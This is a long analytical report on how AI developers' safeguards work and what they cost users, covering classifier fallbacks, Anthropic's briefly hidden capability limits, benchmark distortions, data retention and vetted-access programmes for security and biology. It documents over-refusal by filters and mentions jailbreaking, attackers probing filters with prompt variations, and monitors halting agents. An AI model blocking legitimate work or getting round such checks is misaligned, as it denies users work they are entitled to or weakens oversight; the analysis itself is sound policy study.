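Anthropic also matches filter strictness to ability in its other models. Claude Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks, so it has lighter biology filters. The more capable Opus 5.5 has filters similar to Fable's and passes dual-use biology requests down to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 5 may therefore answer a virology question that Opus 5.5 would pass down, because a stronger model's answer could do more damage even though the question is equally likely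 to be dangerous.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and kept strong safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It still tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks, even routine ones, and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. Anthropic had introduced the biology restrictions in June "for the time being", but five months and two upgrades later, professional biologists still had to apply for separate access to get past them.

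*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a biology test in which teams worked on difficult scientific problems with the unrestricted model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' results without the model would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz agrees that the model remains below the CB-2 threshold but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed it. Until Anthropic does, biologists cannot predict when it might tighten their access again.

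### The case against broad blocking

A company that sets its own threshold may underestimate *C*, the harm done by flagging a legitimate request, because much of that harm falls on other people. Suppose the filter sends a medical question to Opus 4.8, which misses a dangerous drug interaction that Fable 5 would have noticed. A count of fallbacks would not show the harm to the patient. In cybersecurity, blocking a defender may leave a flaw open for longer while attackers look for it with other tools.

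Blocking can also drive users away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If such users move to a less guarded model, Anthropic loses its chance to monitor the few who are dangerous. Blocking them also prevents less harm. If an attacker can do a fraction *s* of the damage with another model, blocking saves only (1 − *s*)*H*, and the threshold rises to

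*C* / (*C* + (1 − *s*)*H*).

When people could do 90% of the harm with another model, Filter B is worth using only if a missed danger costs more than about $420,000, ten times the earlier figure.

Anthropic's best reply is that *s* was small for the most dangerous tasks. By its account, no other model could match the one behind Fable 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an attacker who left would get weaker help. Legitimate users lose less, because a fallback gives them Opus 4.8's answer instead of Fable 5's. Wrongly blocking a request is also easier to remedy than wrongly allowing one, which favours caution. A blocked student can reword a question or ask another model, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread.

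This reply is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity, where weaker models can already do much of the work and defenders gain a lot from the same skills. Anthropic cites the long-standing view among security specialists that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and by September it had begun to allow part of that work. The reply also doesn't justify blocking a harmless question about giraffes for longer than it takes to build a filter that can recognise it as harmless. And *s* is likely to grow. Around the time of Fable 5's launch, SC Media reported Anthropic's prediction that other companies could soon release models of the same class with fewer protections. Once they do, each block will prevent less harm but inconvenience legitimate users just as much.

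## What do safeguards cost the people who use the model?

Most people who triggered one of Fable 5's broad filters got a weaker answer to a harmless question. In the week of the launch, a reporter asked the model about cancer, including how misinformation about it spreads online. The app switched to Opus 4.8 and showed a notice saying that its safety measures "may flag safe, normal content as well", according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). Claburn reported similar complaints from customers the day after the launch in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026).

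Even some of the model's admirers thought the filters were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the release "super exciting" but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Other users hardly mentioned the filters. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote mainly that Fable 5 was far better than almost any other public model he had used.

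Programmers complained more in July, when Fable 5 returned from its government-ordered withdrawal with an extra cybersecurity classifier. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes users who were switched to Opus 4.8 when they asked the model to find unused lines in their code. People working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and everyday programming terms such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a switch. In Rust, "unsafe" marks code whose memory use the language cannot fully check. These reports came largely from Reddit and individual developers, so they show which kinds of work set off the filter but not how often.

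A user may also struggle to find out what caused a block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text the user never typed can cause one. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message, which is easy when the problem is one sentence but much harder when it is somewhere in a long file.

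### How many requests were affected?

Three percentages for Anthropic's safeguards are easy to confuse, because each counts something different.

| Figure | What it counts | Which safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered at least once | Fable 5's visible classifiers at launch |
| 0.05% | Requests flagged in real traffic | An experimental filter for weapons questions, from research published in January 2026 |
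| 0.03% | Estimated share of traffic affected | Fable 5's original hidden limits on help with frontier AI development |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's launch post. The second comes from Cunningham and colleagues' work on classifiers that use less compute and does not describe Fable 5.

A session can contain many requests, so the first two figures are closer than they look. If a filter flags 0.05% of requests at random, a session of 100 requests has about a 4.9% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰). But Fable 5's rate per request was probably well above 0.05%, because its filters covered far more subjects than the experimental one and many sessions are short.

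Anthropic's system card also reports "very low rates of over-refusal", meaning the model seldom refuses harmless requests. That result covers the model's own answers on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, but not the new classifiers, which can block a question the model would have answered.

### The hidden safeguards

Fable 5's hidden safeguard at launch applied to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, for example by building systems for pretraining or designing AI chips. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, which explained that Fable 5 would not switch models in these cases. Anthropic would instead make its answers less effective, using one of three methods:

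- rewriting the user's prompt before the model reads it;
- adding a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction;
- fine-tuning, in this case by training a small set of weights to change how the model responds.

Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company worried about speeding up developers who might release equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

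According to a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic hid the limits because hidden safeguards could be "targeted more narrowly", so it could ship them quickly with few false positives. Attackers can learn from a visible block, so a visible filter also has to catch their rephrased attempts. That filter takes longer to build and blocks more innocent requests.

Users cannot correct a safeguard's mistakes when its effects are hidden. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to write code for two ways of training a small model, and the safeguard wrongly weakens the code for one of them. The engineer may conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it. With a visible fallback, they would know to check the code or try another model. Hidden limits also affect people whose requests never trigger them, because anyone in the field who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether Anthropic made it worse.

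The policy drew fierce criticism. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for training its models on the open internet while forbidding others to train on the models' output.

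Howard's objection also applies to visible limits. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, but he called the original policy a serious mistake.

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified, as was already the case for biology and cybersecurity. Software that used the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11.

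The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon triggered the new fallback with an apparently harmless request to fix possible errors in the mathematics of a published machine learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

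Visible filtering seems to have become more precise since then. By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it gave no figures. It still blocks a narrow set of requests in that category. Hiding the limits may have saved Anthropic some weeks of work on the classifier, but the company had disclosed them in a public document on the first day, so rival developers already knew to compare Fable 5's answers with another model's.

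### Which model did the benchmarks test?

Fallbacks also made it harder to measure how good Fable 5 was. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. When a classifier blocks one of them, the tester can let Opus 4.8 answer it or count it as a failure. Including Opus's answers gives a score for a mixture of two models, while counting blocks as failures lowers Fable 5's score for tasks it never attempted.

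*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from several independent testers in June.

| Benchmark | Tasks affected | Score including Opus 4.8's answers | Score on another basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | 64.9, first place | Not reported |
| Vals Index, a set of economically useful tasks | Not reported | 75.14% | 74.92% with blocks counted as failures |
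| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | Not reported | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place, with blocks counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks with checkable results | About 35% | 22.0% | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone |

On the science questions, the two scores differ by about 38 percentage points. Opus 4.8 supplied the correct answers that account for this difference, about two-fifths of all those credited to "Fable 5". On the Vals Index the two scores are nearly the same, presumably because few of its tasks involved the filtered subjects.

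These results also measure over-refusal, since the testers were setting exam questions and ordinary work tasks, not trying to cause harm. Vals AI, which ran two of these tests, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The small outside test of 120 exam questions had found a similar pattern, in which the safeguards blocked school biology but not mathematics. But benchmarks contain more science than most people's conversations do, so the 8% and 35% figures don't predict how often a typical customer will be interrupted.

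A buyer needs to know how much of their own work the filter will block. Suppose Fable 5 completes 80% of a company's tasks and Opus 4.8 completes 70%. At an accounting firm where the filter flags 2% of tasks, the combined success rate is

(98% × 80%) + (2% × 70%) = 79.8%.

At a biology company that sees the same headline benchmark score but has 60% of its requests flagged, the success rate falls to 74%, so Fable 5 is only 4 points better than using Opus 4.8 for everything. If the company's software treats a block as a failure, the rate is 32%, and the company would do much better with Opus 4.8.

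Later versions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, compared scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the testers ran with production safeguards on. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with lighter safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%. The difference is a rough estimate of how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance on that kind of work.

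Any such measurement can go out of date at any time, because Anthropic can adjust the filters without releasing a new model. A company choosing a model should therefore test it on its own tasks with the safeguards on, record which model answered each task, and repeat the test after major filter updates. Some testers could not run their tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, for example, declined to submit its private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

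### Why long tasks suffer most

A chat user who gets a false alarm loses one good answer. An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a job, and a false alarm at any of them can interrupt the whole thing. If each step has an independent chance *f* of a false flag, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Interrupted if *f* is 0.1% | Interrupted if *f* is 0.01% |
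|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

A filter that wrongly flags one step in a thousand would interrupt nearly one in ten 100-step jobs. To interrupt fewer than 5% of 1,000-step jobs, it could wrongly flag no more than about one step in 20,000. So as models take on longer tasks, developers need more precise filters just to keep the rate of interruptions the same.

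A switch can affect many steps besides the flagged one. In the 100-step example, if the agent stays on the weaker model after a fallback, about 4.9% of all steps run on that model, roughly fifty times the share the filter flagged. Some of those steps may depend on a plan that only the stronger model could carry out. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task. The pass rate was 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted and 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

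In practice false flags tend to cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent that repeatedly reads the same security manual may trigger the filter each time, while one that edits spreadsheets may never trigger it. Clustering reduces the number of jobs interrupted but makes some kinds of work almost impossible. If 1,000 jobs of 100 steps each produced 100 false flags in total, flags spread at random would interrupt about 95 jobs. If instead ten jobs had ten flags each, only those ten would be interrupted, but restarting them would probably not help.

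An interruption is also worse when the agent is changing something. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database could leave records in two places. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent save its progress and make changes that are easy to undo. Their software also has to detect the block. When no fallback is set up, Anthropic's API returns code 200, the standard web code for success, along with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only for error codes could treat the block as a finished answer.

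Similarly, if OpenAI's misalignment monitor stops a GPT-6 Astra task by mistake, a legitimate user loses the rest of the job. The monitor may still be worth having, because stopping an agent that is deleting the wrong files could prevent far more harm than the false alarms cause.

Some customers may get more done with a weaker model if its safeguards interrupt it less often. Suppose one model finishes 90% of its uninterrupted jobs but loses 9.5% of all jobs to false flags. It succeeds about 81% of the time. A second model that finishes 85% of its uninterrupted jobs and loses only 1% to false flags succeeds about 84% of the time. Anthropic's customers have a similar choice between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Opus 5 is less capable, but its cybersecurity checks cause fewer fallbacks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

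### Thirty days of confidential data

Some safeguards require the provider to keep data, which businesses may find hard to accept even if they never trigger a filter. Before Fable 5, eligible organisations could use Claude with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic did not store their prompts or Claude's answers after processing them. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Fable and Mythos models on every platform. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

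The stored data helps Anthropic spot attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

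These protections did not satisfy customers whose own rules restrict who may hold or see the data they handle, such as law firms with privileged documents and drug companies with confidential safety reports. Adding another company that stores such data can mean notifying every client and changing contracts. Customers who could not accept retention had to stay on earlier Claude models and went without Fable 5's extra ability.

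In September, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after working with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer's security team. No Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

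The system reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system's alerts contain neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic calls each alert a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to the structured arguments of the same name that developers use to justify a launch. When Anthropic's models run on Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within the provider's systems.

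Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that the real-time classifiers still apply and that the company may withdraw the arrangement. For these customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the long-term monitoring it had considered necessary in June. It may have judged that large, identifiable businesses were less likely to attack anyone, but an intruder using a business's stolen password would also have avoided that monitoring.

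OpenAI took a similar approach with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and the content stays either on the customer's systems or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can use these to decide whether to act against an account. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers.

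Alerting the customer works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password or an agent has exceeded its instructions, because the customer wants to stop the activity, but it works badly when the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's design handles that case more directly because OpenAI also learns of the alert, though its staff must act without seeing what the customer wrote.

### What to do with a flagged request

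A company that cannot yet build a more precise filter can still change what happens when the filter triggers.

| Response | What the user gets | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Requests where even limited help could be dangerous | A mistake leaves an honest user with nothing |
| Fallback | A weaker model's answer | Tasks the weaker model can do safely and well | Quality drops, and software may not expect the change |
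| Partial answer | General help without the dangerous details | Questions with clearly separable safe and risky parts | A professional may need exactly the missing details |
| Warning | A pause and a choice about how to continue | Ambiguous actions that the user can check | Someone must be there to respond, and an attacker may simply approve |
| Appeal | A review after the block | Legitimate work that the filter blocks repeatedly | The answer may come too late for the current task |

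When a safeguard blocks a single question in a chat, switching to a weaker model usually disrupts the user least. On a long task, pausing may be better, especially if the remaining steps are hard to undo. Anthropic's apps allow both. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a less capable model themselves. Pausing helps only if someone is watching, so an agent working overnight might sit idle until morning.

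With any of these responses, the company must decide how much to explain. Identifying the exact phrase that caused a block would help honest users, but it would also help attackers. Anthropic's API reports the category of the refusal, such as cybersecurity, which reveals less than quoting the text. The category is enough for a programmer to choose a fallback, but it may not be enough to find the problem in a 50-page document.

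Privacy protections can make it harder for users to provide the evidence an appeal needs. Anthropic lets users report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and uses the reports to improve its filters. Under OpenAI's private system, customers can investigate an alert using their own records and choose whether to share anything with OpenAI. A law firm that wants to overturn a mistaken decision may therefore have to show OpenAI some of the documents it wanted to keep private.

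## When is a capability kept for vetted users?

When a company cannot tell from a request whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, it can try to find out who is asking. Under trusted access, it checks users in advance and lets those who pass use capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. A hospital's security team and an anonymous user might both ask for code that exploits a flaw in a patient-records system, but the security team is much more likely to want the flaw fixed.

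### How vetting lowers the risk

Suppose 10,000 anonymous users each ask for exploit code, and 10 of them are attackers. As in the filter example, blocking a harmless request costs $2 and answering a dangerous one costs $20,000. Answering a request then costs $20 on average (1 in 1,000 × $20,000), while blocking it costs about $2, so the company should block them all.

Now suppose the company vets everyone, and its checks pass 90% of honest users but only 1% of attackers. That leaves 8,991 honest requests and, on average, 0.1 from attackers, so about 1 request in 90,000 comes from an attacker. The expected damage per request falls to about 22 cents, which makes answering cheaper than blocking, although the checks also turn away 999 honest people.

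Giving vetted users access to a capability is better than blocking it only if approved accounts are hard to steal. Once thieves send more than about 1 in 10,000 of the requests from those accounts, blocking is the better choice.

Vetting may also be too weak for the most dangerous tasks. If a harmful request that vetting misses causes $2 million in damage, each vetted request carries about $22 of expected damage. The company should then answer only if a refusal would cost the customer more than $22, as it might for a bank with no other good way to test its payment system. It therefore makes sense to require a stronger reason for access to a riskier capability.

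### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners for the model, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own and open-source code for flaws or testing their systems by trying to break in. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

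On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose partners based on how much harm refusing them access would do, as well as on whether it trusted them.

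Anthropic justified the restriction mainly by citing the model's findings, which included serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

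Those counts are impressive, but they do not show how many flaws an older model would have found with the same money and effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

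Epoch AI's review supports keeping the model from the public, because an attacker needs a working exploit. It gives less support to the idea that Glasswing members gained a large advantage, since much of their work was finding flaws. In Anthropic's tests in June, weaker models found the same flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5. These results are consistent with the review, though the tests covered only the flaws in one report.

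### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were not robust enough for it to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer whose safeguards were. It released Fable 5 on June 9.

The two announcements can be reconciled. Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's filters were strong but imprecise, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to some of the people whose legitimate work the filters blocked. These were Glasswing members and, according to the health-industry outlet HLTH (2026), selected biology researchers.

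With this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a separate model for specialists. But anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users. A single problem can also make both products unavailable, as happened in June when a government order based on nationality led Anthropic to suspend both. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations before it restored Fable 5 to the public.

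Anthropic still reserves one version of its strongest model, Mythos 5.2, for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model and gives separate scores where Fable's safeguards interfere. On a test of agents doing scientific tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so a customer doing such work would gain little from being vetted.

### Tiers for security work

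OpenAI began vetting security users in February 2026, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks, and added further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Members could apply for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

Until October 6, Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

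| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration; the applicant's security work; login security | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | All of that, plus evidence of skill or standing, background checks and company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits |
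| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government; authority to test critical systems; why Red Team Access is not enough | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use; for individuals, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but usually not on Astra |
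| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, intended use and ability to strengthen defences | Fewer refusals on Astra; specialised Cyber models |

OpenAI requires customers using GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest hacking model, to get an approval in addition to Daybreak Red and to connect from approved network addresses.

As evidence for Anthropic's Red Team tier, a testing firm can show either a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with offensive-security certificates and supplies a recent client reference or test report. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks organisations to attest that they have the security controls, so Anthropic relies partly on the customer's word.

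Some safeguards still apply to vetted users. Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent in every tier. By default, it also stores members' data and has people review what its automated systems flag. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it for particular staff or projects, and in the Codex app the user must also switch it on. An approved engineer doing ordinary programming therefore works under the standard safeguards, which limits the harm from a stolen session or an agent's mistake.

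### Biology

Biologists are harder to vet than security testers. A tester can show written permission from the owner of a computer system, but a pathogen such as influenza has no owner to give permission, so a biology programme has to rely more on the applicant's institution and its controls.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted version of the company's services to select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Before admitting an institution, OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, for vetted organisations. Approved uses on its life-sciences application form range from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching. Applicants warrant that they have ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel, and basic controls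 against insider threats.

Anthropic was slower to open vetted access to biologists. In late August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme developed with the US government. Life scientists can now apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic says gives professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The default 30-day retention for Mythos models also applies to these users.

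Approval in one field does not carry over to another. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a hospital's security team could get permission to write exploits and still have its virology questions blocked.

### Who gets left out

In one announcement, Anthropic said that Glasswing had about 200 members in June and estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing included at most one in a thousand of them.

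Anthropic can reply that its members protect many others. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a small clinic that installs the update benefits without using Mythos. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and lets open-source maintainers apply for access. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, where people must approve each change. This is a good argument for widely shared software, but these measures do little for a clinic whose weakness is a badly configured server or a program that a former employee wrote.

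The October tiers help more, because an independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan can now apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. But neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tier, even though a freelance tester may do the same work as a large firm's staff.

Defenders outside the United States have had less access. All the launch partners were American. The June expansion reached other countries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the new members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Foreign banks that want Anthropic's highest tier must also accept a review involving the US government, which some may be unwilling to do. It is reasonable for the companies to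 start where they can verify people and work with the authorities, but hospitals in other countries can be attacked too.

Vetting also excludes people by mistake. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said that Anthropic's programme accepted them at once but OpenAI's rejected them, even after they passed its identity check. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. One complaint does not show how common this is, but OpenAI states on its help page that support cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

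Even successful applicants give up some privacy. Depending on the verification method, Anthropic may store a scan of the user's identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of their face, according to the news site Techzine.

### Stolen and misused accounts

An approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and also relies on its other safeguards.

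Both companies have tightened login rules. Individual Daybreak members had to register a physical security key by October 1 or lose access. Someone who steals a member's password would also need to steal the key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that these members also go through a government ID check. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen one stops working within a week. It plans to stop allowing API keys in that tier on December 15.

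A legitimate user can still decide to misuse the model. User limits, background checks and monitoring reduce that risk but cannot eliminate it. Monitoring is difficult because an authorised test attack on a power grid looks much like a real attack. Anthropic tells in-house red teams to get approval for each test beforehand from someone with authority over the system, which gives an investigator something to check.

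Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

### Who chooses, and for how long?

Trusted access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have helped them against competitors as well as hackers. Axios also pointed out that restricted access lets AI companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

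The companies can argue that someone has to choose who gets access while open access is unsafe, and that published criteria are fairer than lobbying. Anthropic's October rules are an improvement in this respect. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and OpenAI warns customers that a contract or purchase does not guarantee Daybreak access. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. At Glasswing's launch, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called Anthropic's restraint responsible but "ultimately voluntary", and argued that the next developer might not show any restraint.

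Restricting one model only delays wider access to its capabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months. On September 1, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said Astra could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026)). OpenAI also restricted those abilities, so outsiders did not immediately get an equivalent model without safeguards.

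The abilities have also spread across Anthropic's own models. With safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Restricting Mythos while leaving Opus unguarded would have protected very little, which is a good reason for the October programme to cover both.

The extra time is more useful the faster defenders act. To fix 10,000 serious flaws in seven months, the lead that Epoch AI estimated, they would have to patch about 1,400 a month. That seems achievable, since CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, then running on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But defenders keep finding new flaws, and a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, which CyberScoop also cites, that organisations were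 "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Anthropic considers checking, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck now, so a longer delay would help less without more people to do that work.

### What it takes to run the programme

The security team has to examine the evidence that applicants submit. Anthropic asks for links to public registries and certification bodies because a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but is currently taking longer because of high demand. After approval, staff have to investigate suspicious use and withdraw access where necessary. Gaps in a partner's systems can also keep out a whole group of customers. Amazon Bedrock, for example, does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so most organisations that use Claude there cannot join the Cyber Verification Program.

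Lawyers must define what the customer may do with the access, especially on behalf of others. Anthropic's basic approval covers only security work on the customer's own systems and independent research into flaws. A firm that wants to test clients' systems needs a separate approval, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let users prompt it. OpenAI forbids customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval and directs companies that want it to a separate partner programme.

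Sales staff must not promise access that the reviewers may refuse. They also have to explain delays after approval. A customer who buys Mythos through a cloud provider waits about five more business days, and one with a committed contract must complete another form and accept a private offer.

The customer's administrators also have to keep the number of users within a limit. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards that limit, and exceeding it cuts off access for all of the organisation's workspaces until the number comes down. A company with 80 administrators would exceed the 75-person limit for Red Team Access before adding any testers.

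## What do laws and governments require before a launch?

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to get government permission before releasing a frontier model. The laws there mostly require the company to publish its safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. But three days after Fable 5's launch, a US government order led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. The order relied on export law, so a company's lawyers have to consider older government powers as well as the new AI laws.

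### Three laws on frontier models

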